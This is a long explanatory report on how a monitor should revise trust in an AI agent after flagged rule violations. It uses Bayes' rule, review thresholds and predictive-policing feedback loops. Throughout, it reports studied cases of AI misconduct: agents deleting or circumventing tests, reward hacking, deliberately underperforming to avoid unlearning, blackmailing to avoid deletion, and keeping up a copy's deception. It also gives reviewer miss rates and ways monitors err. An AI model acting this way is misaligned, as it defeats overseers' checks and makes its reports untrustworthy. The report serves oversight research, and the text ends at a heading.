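# How observers should update trust in an AI system after recorded violations of its rules

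## The monitor's choice and the record it works from

People who deploy AI systems usually set rules for them, and many record violations. They use the record to decide how closely to check a system's next piece of work, or whether to give it any. This is partly a statistical problem, since a past violation is evidence about future ones, and partly a strategic one, since a system may behave differently if its record has consequences. Economists have worked on both problems since the early 1980s, mostly as they apply to firms, sellers and convicted offenders.

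In a hypothetical case, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision) is forbidden to edit the automated tests that check its code, because it could use such edits to make faulty code pass. A reviewer finds that the agent deleted a failing test. For the next task, the monitor must choose whether to use the agent and accept its work unread, use it and have someone check the work, or stop using it.

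### The terms

The *monitor* is the engineer, team or program that observes the system, keeps its record and decides how closely to check it. A *violation* is an action by the system that breaks one of its rules, whether or not anyone notices. A *flag* is a recorded finding that a violation occurred. The agent may have deleted other tests last month in work that nobody read, and those violations would have no flags. The flag for Monday's deletion would be a mistake if it turns out that the agent was following its instructions.

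The *record* holds the flags together with the reviewed tasks that produced none. One flag in 10 reviewed tasks and one flag in 2,000 suggest very different agents, and a monitor who logs only the flags cannot tell them apart. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, describes a fuller history that would also cover resources used, deadlines, adherence to constraints and output quality. It warns that an agent could inflate a naive version of this history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It also raises the concern that an agent could take the blame for faithfully carrying out a malicious human instruction. The coding agent's monitor would therefore want to know how hard the agent's unflagged tasks were, and who asked for what on Monday.

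*Trust* is the monitor's estimate of how likely the system is to comply on the next task. Gozzini's *Reputation, Trust, and Reputation Games* quotes a similar definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who describes trust as a subjective probability that someone else will perform a particular action, held before one can check. Tomašev and colleagues use the word both for the delegator's degree of belief and for the threshold the delegator sets for a given task. It is better to keep these separate, because the belief comes from the record and the threshold comes from the stakes, and a monitor can revise either one without changing the other.

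*Scrutiny* is how much of the system's work someone reviews, and how thoroughly. A reviewer might look only at the finished code, or also at the intermediate steps and the agent's written reasoning, though that reasoning does not always match what goes on inside the model.

A *type* is a lasting disposition of the system, such as reliable or unreliable, that the monitor cannot see directly. Some types act the same way whatever the consequences; Mailath, in an encyclopedia article on reputation, gives "commitment type" as one name for a player of this sort. A *strategic system* complies or not depending on the consequences it expects, including the chance of being caught. The monitor's policy and a strategic system's conduct depend on each other, so the thing to look for is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Driving on the right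 is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the left, because in either case a lone driver who switched sides would risk a crash. A situation can have several equilibria, and the parties may be stuck in a bad one.

### Three options and two thresholds

For the next task, the monitor can use the system without review, use it with review, or exclude it. The best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the system will commit a violation on that task, and on what is at stake. Suppose a finished task has a value of 5, an uncaught violation has a value of −100, a review has a value of −1, and a review catches 80% of violations. These numbers are illustrative, and the values can be in any single unit.

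Without review, the monitor gains 5 from the task but loses 100 with probability *p*, so the task is worth 5 − 100*p* on average. Review reduces the gain from 5 to 4, but the monitor then loses 100 only if the system commits a violation and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability 0.2*p*. The task is then worth 4 − 20*p* on average. Exclusion is worth 0 because the task isn't done, so the monitor neither gains nor loses anything.

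A review therefore lowers the expected payoff by 1 and prevents an expected loss of 80*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 1/80, or 1.25%. The expected payoff of reviewed use, 4 − 20*p*, falls to zero at *p* = 20%.

| Violation probability | Value without review | Value with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.50 | 3.90 | Use without review |
| 1.25% | 3.75 | 3.75 | Either |
| 3% | 2.00 | 3.40 | Use with review |
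| 10% | −5.00 | 2.00 | Use with review |
| 20% | −15.00 | 0.00 | Review or exclude |
| 30% | −25.00 | −2.00 | Exclude |

The lower threshold may seem strict, but it follows from the loss from a violation being twenty times the gain from a task. The monitor should therefore check all the work of a system that complies on 98 tasks out of 100. The upper threshold is more lenient because a system that breaks a rule on one task in six is still worth using if someone checks its work. If review were impossible, the monitor would have to give the system up at a violation rate of 5%, where 5 − 100*p* reaches zero.

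Monday's flag should therefore change what the monitor does only if it moves the estimate across one of the two thresholds. A rise from 0.2% to 0.9% is a large relative loss of trust, but it should not change what the monitor does. After a rise from 1% to 3%, the monitor should begin review. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how far one flag should move the estimate.

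In general, let *v* be the value of the task, *h* the harm of an uncaught violation, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the share of violations that a review catches. The monitor should review once *p* exceeds *c*/(*dh*), and exclude once *p* exceeds (*v* − *c*)/((1 − *d*)*h*). Review is the best choice for some values of *p* only if *c* is less than *dv*, which is 4 in the example. If a review costs more than that, the monitor should go straight from unreviewed use to exclusion as *p* rises.

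Better reviewing raises the upper threshold much more than it lowers the lower one. When reviews catch half of violations, the thresholds are 2% and 8%. Catching 95% moves them to about 1.05% and 80%. A monitor that can improve its reviews therefore has much less need to exclude anyone.

Both thresholds fall in proportion as the harm from an uncaught violation rises. If an uncaught violation costs 1,000, the monitor should review above 0.125% and exclude above 2%. If it costs only 10, because someone can easily undo the damage, the monitor should review above 12.5% and never exclude. The same agent with the same record can therefore be allowed to work without review on one task and be excluded from another. Tomašev and colleagues write that an agent with a high overall reputation may still not meet the threshold for a high-stakes task. Their scheme has much the same levels as the example: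 minimal intervention for agents with high reputations, mandatory oversight and transaction caps for agents with low trust, and immediate withdrawal of permissions when an agent's reputation score suddenly drops.

One simplification in the example is that a caught violation causes no loss beyond the review, as when the reviewer restores the deleted test and the rest of the work survives. If a caught violation spoiled the whole task, the thresholds would shift only slightly, to about 1.3% and 16.7%.

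The value of exclusion matters more. If a substitute can do the task at a net value of 3, the monitor should drop the flagged system once 4 − 20*p* falls below 3, which happens when *p* exceeds 5% instead of 20%. The monitor loses little by excluding a system when good substitutes are plentiful. *The Economics of Stigma* (2007) applies a related idea to people with criminal records. When the authorities detect more crime, people have to search longer for a law-abiding partner and may therefore shun offenders less. A monitor is in a similar position when every available system has some flags.

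In the example, with *p* fixed, the value of reviewing half of the tasks is exactly the average of reviewing all and reviewing none, so sampling is never better than the better of those two options. Spot checks make sense only when a review does more than catch a violation in the task being reviewed, for example if it might help the monitor learn about the system or give the system a reason to comply.

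### Information and incentives

A record can matter because it gives the monitor evidence of a lasting disposition. If some agents habitually delete inconvenient tests and others almost never do, a deletion makes it more likely that this agent is a habitual deleter and will delete tests again. This report calls this the *information effect*. The system needs no particular abilities for the effect to apply, so even a smoke detector that has failed twice has a record in this sense.

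Keeping a record can also deter violations. If flags can lead to closer review or the loss of future tasks, and systems change their conduct in response to that prospect, then keeping a record lowers the violation rate among systems that have never been flagged. This *incentive effect* works only on strategic systems.

The two effects correspond to two problems economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates adverse selection with an Airbnb host who knows the apartment is defective and lists it anyway. Moral hazard arises when quality depends on actions the other side cannot observe, such as how well the host cleans.

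Both problems can be present in the same market. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change on eBay that made the market more transparent to buyers. They conclude that outcomes improved mainly because sellers behaved better, a reduction in moral hazard. Sellers with poorer ratings before the change saw their ratings rise, but still tended to be rated below others afterwards. This suggests that sellers responded to incentives and also differed from one another in some lasting way. Human sellers whose income depends on their ratings are a favourable case for the incentive effect, so the finding does not automatically apply to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues write that the fear of a damaged reputation will give agents a powerful reason to act reliably, but this describes how a market of agents should work and still needs testing.

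The theory that joins the two effects dates from two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, asked why an established firm would fight a newcomer with ruinous price cuts when sharing the market would cost it less. Both pairs found that, in a contest with a known end, fighting can deter other possible newcomers only if they have some doubt about what kind of firm they face. Without any doubt, as Milgrom and Roberts put it, past behaviour is irrelevant to forecasts of future behaviour. A very small doubt is enough to make past behaviour useful for predicting what the firm will do, and because newcomers use it that way, the firm has a reason to shape its record.

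In these papers, the incentive effect arises from the information effect. A monitor can also create an incentive directly by committing to a *strike limit*, a number of flags at which it stops trusting a system. A flag can then deter violations even if it provides no information about the system. Incentives encourage whatever conduct the record rewards, which need not be good. In both papers, for example, the firm builds a reputation for aggression.

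Milgrom and Roberts expected reputations to form wherever parties are unsure of one another's options or motives and either deal with each other repeatedly or can observe each other's past dealings with others. These conditions cover a monitor and a coding agent. Kreps and Wilson were more cautious about what such models can establish. They found that small changes in what the players initially think possible greatly change the course of the game, and that game theory provides no way to choose those starting assumptions. A monitor has the same problem, because its conclusions depend on which types of system it considered possible at the start.

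The idea of *stigma*, a public mark for a past violation that changes how later partners treat its bearer, comes from research on criminal records. *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality* (Rasmusen, 1996) explains it by employers' pursuit of profit. If conviction tends to go with lower productivity, an employer who cares only about profit will pay convicted workers less, even without disliking criminals. The lower wage is a penalty, as a jail term is, and may deter crime even where the official penalty is zero. The evidence on the size of this penalty is mixed. Among the studies Rasmusen cites, one found short-run income losses of 39% after bank embezzlement and 41% after bank larceny. Others found that arrests reduced young people's earnings only briefly, and some found that wages rose after conviction, perhaps because the jobs open to convicted people pay more at first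 but offer less chance of advancement.

The information effect and the incentive effect can work in opposite directions. Suppose the monitor excludes any agent at its third flag, and the coding agent has two. The two flags suggest that the agent is careless, which raises the estimate of *p*. But a third flag would end its use, so if the agent is strategic, it now has more reason to comply than before, which lowers *p*.

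A good record can mislead in the same way. Suppose a strategic agent violates its rules on 1% of tasks when it expects review and on 10% when it does not. A monitor who has reviewed every task will correctly estimate the rate at 1%, see that this is below the 1.25% threshold, and stop reviewing, expecting to gain 4 per task. Once the agent adjusts, the monitor loses 5 per task (5 − 10), whereas continued review would have gained 3.8. The estimate was accurate for the agent under review, so reviewing another thousand tasks first would have made the monitor more confident in it without revealing the 10% rate.

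## What one flagged violation shows

Suppose for now that the coding agent has a fixed disposition and breaks its rules equally often whether or not anyone monitors its work. The flag for Monday's deleted test then matters only as evidence of that disposition, and its weight depends on how much more often unreliable agents get such flags than reliable agents do.

### Bayes' rule applied to a flag

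Suppose an agent is either unreliable, violating its rules on 30% of tasks, or reliable, violating them on 0.5%. Before Monday, the monitor gave this agent a 2% chance of being unreliable. The reviewer catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the tasks on which the agent complied. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 2% chance of being unreliable corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. The rule is then:

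odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a flag is if the agent is unreliable than if it is reliable. Let *r* be the share of tasks on which an agent commits a violation, *d* the share of violations that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of compliant tasks that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewed task is flagged with probability *dr* + *f*(1 − *r*). For an unreliable agent, this is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.005 × 0.70, or 24.35%. For a reliable one, it is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.995, or 0.90%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 27.

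Multiplying 0.0204 by 27 gives odds of 0.55, or a 36% probability, that the agent is unreliable. It is still more likely to be reliable than not. Reliable agents are rarely flagged, but they are so much more common than unreliable ones that they account for almost two thirds of flags.

The chance of a violation on the next task is the average of the two types' rates, weighted by how likely each type is. Before Monday it was 1.1%. After the flag it is 0.36 × 30% + 0.64 × 0.5%, or 11%. A second flag multiplies the odds by 27 again and raises the estimate to 28%. With the thresholds of 1.25% and 20% from the earlier example, the monitor should accept the agent's work unread before the first flag, review it after one flag, and exclude the agent after two.

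A review that raises no flag is also evidence. A reviewed task goes unflagged with probability 75.65% if the agent is unreliable and 99.10% if it is reliable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.76, so each clean review cuts the odds that the agent is unreliable by about a quarter. After one flag, 11 clean reviews leave the estimated probability that the agent is unreliable at 1.31%, and the twelfth brings it below the threshold.

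| Record | Chance that the agent is unreliable | Chance of a violation on the next task | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews yet | 2% | 1.1% | Use without review |
| One flag | 36% | 11% | Use with review |
| One flag, 6 clean reviews | 10% | 3.4% | Use with review |
| One flag, 12 clean reviews | 2.1% | 1.1% | Use without review |
| Two flags | 94% | 28% | Exclude |

The order of the results doesn't affect the estimate, because the monitor updates it only by multiplying. One flag and 12 clean reviews give the same estimate whether the flag comes first or last.

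Much depends on the starting estimate. If the monitor had begun with a 10% chance that the agent was unreliable, a single flag would have raised the violation estimate to 23%, enough for exclusion. If it had begun with 0.1%, the flag would have raised the estimate only to 1.28%, barely enough for review. Experience with similar systems can supply this starting point. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, gives an example. Its author would once have expected some chance that such capable models were scheming, meaning that they performed well in training to protect their own long-term goals. But the models' written reasoning in ordinary training contained no trace of scheming. The more likely a scheming model would have been to leave traces, the more their absence lowers the estimate.

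The estimate also depends on the violation rate assumed for unreliable agents. If they violated on 5% of tasks instead of 30%, the flag's likelihood ratio would be only 5, and the estimate would stay under 1%. The monitor could then ignore the flag, and it would also learn very little from each clean review, because even an unreliable agent would comply on 19 tasks out of 20.

### Missed violations and false alarms

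If the reviewer never raised false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be 30% divided by 0.5%, or 60, because the share of violations caught would cancel out. A less attentive reviewer would produce fewer flags, but each would be equally strong evidence. False alarms weaken a flag as evidence because they fall on reliable agents about as often as on unreliable ones.

| False alarms per compliant task | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Violation estimate after one flag | Share of flags that are correct |
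|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 16.7% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 27 | 11.0% | 64% |
| 5% | 5.1 | 3.3% | 15% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.6% | 4% |

A second review of the flagged task can therefore be very informative. If it confirms that the agent broke the rule, the likelihood ratio rises from 27 to 60. If it shows that the agent complied, the estimate falls to 0.9%, slightly below its value before the flag, because the review adds one more task on which the agent is known to have followed its rules.

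Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for an automated reviewer. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. A fast filter checks each of these actions, and a slower stage that reasons step by step rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. In the two-type example, a flag from the filter alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 4, and a flag from both stages about 31, so a flag from the full process is much stronger evidence even though the process misses more violations.

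The 17% comes from only 52 actions. The error rates are also per action, and a task may involve many actions. If the classifier judged 20 harmless actions in one task, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 7.7%. The likelihood ratio of a flagged task would then drop from 31 to less than 4.

Error rates also vary with the kind of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, a second-hand account of a stress test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones. It therefore blocked both kinds at nearly the same rate, so a flag in that test was almost no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The testers had put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so ordinary work is probably easier to judge. A monitor should still measure its reviewer's errors on tasks like its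 own, particularly because Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Some false alarms come from simple bugs. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a detector that made OpenAI's o1 model appear to be scheming by scoring an empty file as a covert violation, on a turn when the model had only read files. The researchers also almost dropped another model, Minimax, as inactive because detectors from the same family checked only for covert actions. Minimax was responding openly in 80% to 90% of cases.

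### Why the agent did it

So far, we have assumed that an unreliable agent breaks rules on 30% of tasks of every kind. In practice, the cause of a violation affects which later tasks are risky and what would prevent another violation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate such incidents, discusses a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough to prevent a repeat, but if it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter.

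The explanation of Monday's deletion most favorable to the agent is that its instruction was ambiguous. If someone had told it to get the tests passing and clear out anything obsolete, a reliable agent might have read this as permission to delete a failing test. If both types of agent would have done so equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 1.1%, however much damage the deletion did. The monitor should still rewrite the instruction, since the next agent may make the same mistake.

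Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, tested such an explanation. They gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5% of runs, which looks like an attempt to protect itself, but its written reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. When the researchers edited the material to make clear that the user did not want this, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same edits reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, but Aditya and Gerson are less sure of the explanation there because they could not read o3's full reasoning.

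If a violation comes from a lack of ability, observers should expect more trouble on difficult tasks and less on easy ones. An agent may delete a test because it cannot tell an obsolete test from a useful one. Anthropic describes a similar mistake, in which agents take a shared resource for one set up only for testing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt so that a weaker model would solve mathematics problems better in general. It often just wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, so they attributed the behaviour to poor judgement. A monitor can respond to this kind of failure with checklists, easier tasks or a better model.

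The agent may also have done what its developers rewarded. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. If the developers scored the agent on whether all the tests passed, deleting a failing test was a good way to raise its score. More violations are then likely wherever the agent can improve its score without doing the work. Better instructions may not help much. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that it was very hard to find prompt changes that stopped Gemini 3.5 Flash from cheating at puzzles, though most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. Greater ability may not help either, since *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the usual remedy is to correct the reward or close the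 loophole in the environment. For the coding agent, this could mean keeping the tests where it cannot edit them.

If the agent intended to deceive, further violations are most likely where reviewers would miss them or where the agent could pass them off as mistakes, so review is worth less. If the reviewer would catch only 20% of this agent's violations instead of 80%, reviewed use would be worth 4 − 80*p* with the earlier payoffs, or about −5 at a violation rate of 11%. The monitor should then exclude the agent after one flag, although the same 11% estimate would justify keeping a careless agent under review.

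Anthropic also lists prompt injection as a cause, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them. These violations are likely to recur when the agent reads outside material. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases of agents uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, deleting remote code branches, and trying to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, meaning that the agent went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. An overeager agent can have a high violation rate without any bad motive.

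### Competence and integrity

Psychologists draw a related distinction between trust in someone's competence and trust in their integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines the first as the perception that the person has the skills a job requires, and the second as the perception that the person keeps to acceptable principles. Drawing on earlier research, the paper explains that people expect a skilled person to perform badly sometimes, so they infer little from one poor performance. But they assume that an honest person never acts dishonestly, so they judge someone dishonest after a single dishonest act. Later honesty does little to restore trust, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

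In their two studies, accused people regained more trust by apologising for failures of competence and by denying failures of integrity. This fits the explanation, because an apology confirms that the person did it, which does little harm if observers think anyone could have made the same mistake.

Bayes' rule leads to the same asymmetry under the same assumptions. If reliable agents never committed a certain violation and reviewers never raised false alarms, the flag's likelihood ratio would be infinite and no number of clean tasks could restore trust. With a false-alarm rate of even 0.5%, the ratio would be about 49, and enough clean tasks could restore trust.

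The assumption about honest people does not carry over well to AI systems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs when the prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and in 18% when the researchers removed that instruction. Blackmail would be strong evidence against a person's integrity in almost any setting, but here much of it depended on one instruction. A rate of 18% is still far too high for a system that someone wants to trust, so the blackmail remains evidence against the model's integrity, though weaker evidence than it would be against a person's.

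Incompetence also becomes a weaker excuse as systems improve. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects real incidents from public sources, uses a classifier instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. But the paper notes that for some kinds of behaviour, error becomes a less plausible explanation as models get better at understanding and carrying out complex tasks. A capable and well-meaning agent would seldom delete the wrong test by accident, so the deletion has a higher likelihood ratio in favour of some other explanation.

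### Finding the cause

A single act often has several possible explanations. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) notes that observation alone may not distinguish a system that hides its true goals from one whose goals have drifted away from what people intended. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, notes that studies define scheming in quite different ways. Some count harmful acts that the model was instructed to perform, while others require that nobody prompted or rewarded the act. Obeying a harmful instruction is weak evidence of hidden motives, since a model without hidden motives might obey it too.

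*Model Incrimination* proposes that investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then test these by changing the prompt or the environment and rerunning the task. Because they have no direct access to the true cause, they look for several independent experiments that support the same explanation. Anthropic has automated part of this work in a system called CHIVE, in which an agent edits the prompt and measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses.

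One investigation in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* shows how such tests can predict later violations. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a code library and save its work, but the check blocked the save because the library already contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about someone else in the same position, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it sincerely believed that was right. The investigators concluded that the model was avoiding work. A monitor would therefore expect more violations on laborious tasks.

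The investigators also looked for signs that the model knew the user would disapprove. The model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

The same post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The list was meant to show that such explanations exist, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are among all flags. A benign explanation also doesn't always mean the system is safe. The post counts an act as misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm, but a system may repeat either one.

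Investigations also take a lot of work, and they usually require a full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. False alarms add to that work. In the two-type example, about one flag in three is mistaken when the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but at 5% there would be nearly seven flags to investigate for every real violation.

### One model, many copies

A person's record describes one individual, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI model. All of them share its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If the coding agent's unreliability lies in its weights, Monday's flag should raise the violation estimate for every copy from 1.1% to 11%, and replacing the copy that deleted the test with another would not lower it. Clean reviews also count for all copies, so 12 copies working on unrelated tasks could provide the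 12 clean reviews in a single morning.

How widely a violation applies as evidence depends on its cause. A fault in the weights affects every copy of the model, while an ambiguous instruction affects any model that receives it. Different models may also react differently to the same situation. Aditya and Gerson asked models to improve a funding pitch for a company and let them discover that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi K2.5 often did something other than simply comply, such as refusing the task, and it disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65% of runs. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed it.

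Suppose that ten copies with the same weights, instructions and files received the same task on Monday and all ten deleted the test. Their flags are not independent, so the monitor should not multiply the odds by 27 for each one, which would raise them by a factor of about 200 trillion. In the extreme case, a task leads either every copy to commit the violation or none of them, and the probability that all do is 30% for unreliable weights and 0.5% for reliable ones. If the reviewers' errors are independent, ten flags make a false alarm almost impossible, but they are still evidence from only one situation. Their combined likelihood ratio is 60, the same as for a single confirmed violation, and the estimate rises to 16.7%. Two flags from unrelated tasks would have a likelihood ratio of about 740 and raise it to 28%.

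If one program reviewed all ten copies and made the same error each time, the ten flags would be no stronger evidence than one. Likewise, ten copies that comply on one easy task provide little more evidence than a single copy would.

Copies of a model do not always act alike, because each run involves some chance. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a number-guessing task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs that shared only the model's weights and the task. When they had the model continue from the opening paragraph of its reasoning in one of those six runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. A monitor therefore needs to know how much context the flagged copies shared before deciding how many separate observations they represent.

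Copies can also influence one another. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, the researchers wrote a note and presented it to DeepSeek R1 as coming from an earlier copy of itself. The note described how that copy had tampered with a test and hidden the tampering. R1 often kept up the deception, reasoning that as the same model it should act consistently with the earlier copy. The other models they studied did not do this.

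When many agents misbehave together, it can be hard to tell whether they learned the behaviour from one another or had the same fault from the start. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares incidents that include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In cases where misconduct seemed to spread between agents, it finds the available record consistent with either explanation. A monitor could run the agents again without contact between them. If they still broke the same rule, their shared model or context would be enough to explain the violation.

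## How the amount of checking shapes the record

Suppose two copies of the coding agent each complete 1,000 tasks and break a rule on 2% of them. One team reviews a random 5% of the first copy's tasks, and another team reviews a random 50% of the second copy's. As before, reviewers catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 0.5% of compliant tasks, so a reviewed task has a 2.09% chance of being flagged (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98). The first team will record about 1 flag in its 50 reviews and the second about 10 in its 500, although the two copies behave identically.

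Counting flags can rank systems in the wrong order. A copy that never broke a rule would collect an average of 2.5 false flags in 500 reviews, which is more flags than the violating copy would average in 50. If both teams used the violating copy and dropped it at its third flag, the team doing 50 reviews would have a 9% chance of dropping it, and the team doing 500 would have a 99.8% chance.

### Correcting for the number of reviews

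A fairer measure starts from *g*, the number of flags divided by the number of reviewed tasks. On average *g* equals the flag probability given earlier, *dr* + *f*(1 − *r*), for violation rate *r*, catch rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*. Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (*g* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

Subtracting *f* removes the false alarms, and dividing by *d* − *f* corrects for the violations that reviewers missed. One flag in 50 reviews and 10 flags in 500 both give an estimate of 1.9%, close to the true 2%.

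The estimate from 50 reviews is much less reliable, though. The first team has a 35% chance of seeing no flags, in which case the formula gives a rate slightly below zero. It has a 28% chance of seeing two or more, which gives a rate of 4.4% or higher. The second team's estimate has about an 80% chance of falling between 1.1% and 2.9%.

The formula also assumes that the reviewed tasks are a fair sample of all tasks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks involve editing tests and have a violation rate of 11%, while the other 900 have a rate of 1%, so the overall rate is 2%. A sensible monitor might review half of the first group and 5% of the second. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will find about 5.5 violations in 50 test-editing tasks and 0.45 in 45 others, a rate of 6.3%, which is about three times the true rate. The monitor can correct this by weighting each violation by the number of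 tasks that each reviewed task in its group represents. A violation in the first group then counts as 2 and one in the second as 20, which gives an estimate of 20 violations in 1,000 tasks, or 2%.

No weighting helps if the system behaves differently when someone reviews its work, as a model that recognises tests might. The catch rate can also differ between systems. If one agent hides its violations so well that reviewers catch only 20% of them, a monitor who assumes they catch 80% will estimate the agent's violation rate at 0.5% when the true rate is 2%.

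### When flags decide where reviewers look

A monitor has good reason to review a system more closely after it has been flagged. But closer review finds more violations, and a monitor who relies on the number of violations found will then review the system even more closely.

Researchers have studied this loop in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime from past police records and police patrol the places with the highest forecasts. Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey in *To predict and serve?*. Two clusters of neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, although estimated drug use was roughly even across the city. The researchers then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on the records for each day of 2011.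 It selected areas already over-represented in police records, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

A second simulation had officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these finds to the algorithm's data. The algorithm gave steadily higher odds that most crime was in the areas it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, and no real patrols followed these forecasts, so the simulation shows how the feedback loop works but not how strong it is in practice.

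Something similar happens when reviewers look harder at a flagged system. Suppose they now catch 95% of violations instead of 80%, but also wrongly flag 2% of compliant tasks instead of 0.5%. If the system's violation rate is 2%, its flag rate rises from 2.09% to 3.86%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old error rates gives an estimated violation rate of 4.2%, about double the true rate.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out the long-run result of such a loop. Their model is an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime was recorded in. Every day, the only officer visits the area whose colour is drawn at random from the urn. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

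When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The long-run split of visits is random, and its odds depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If a reviewer chose between the two copies of the coding agent in this way, starting with 1 flag for the first and 10 for the second, the second would end up with 91% of the reviews on average. The chance that the first would end up with more than half is about 1 in 1,000.

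The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ even slightly. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all of the time in the area with the higher rate. Reports from residents, which do not depend on where the officer goes, weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. For someone monitoring an AI system, the equivalent would be complaints from users.

Ensign and colleagues propose that police discard a share of the crimes found in each area equal to that area's share of visits, so an area that receives 90% of the visits has 90% of its finds dropped. Suppose 1,000 reviews are split 900 to 100 between two agents that both have a flag rate of 2.09%. The correction leaves about 1.9 flags for each agent instead of 19 and 2. Weighting each find by the inverse of the visit rate has the same effect, and suits a monitor better because it keeps every find. In simulations with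 the Oakland data that compared the top two areas, the busiest should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent it 100%, and the corrected one settled near the right share. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if officers don't find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

A monitor can avoid much of the problem by recording clean reviews. In the urn model, a visit that finds nothing is not recorded, whereas a monitor who counts flags per reviewed task lowers its estimate after every clean review. An estimate that is too high then leads to more reviews, which correct it, but one that is too low may lead the monitor to stop reviewing, so the error remains. The first team, for example, might see no flags in 50 reviews, stop checking, and never discover the 2% rate.

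Random checks solve this if the monitor uses them properly. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who chose areas at random every day would learn that two areas with equal crime rates were equal. Adding a few random visits and counting their results with the rest is not enough. If the officer in the example with rates of 10% and 11% chose at random on one day in ten, the first area would end up with about 30% of the recorded crimes instead of its fair share of 48%. The monitor should either estimate violation rates from the random reviews alone or weight every review to account for how likely it was to take place.

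### What a clean stretch is worth

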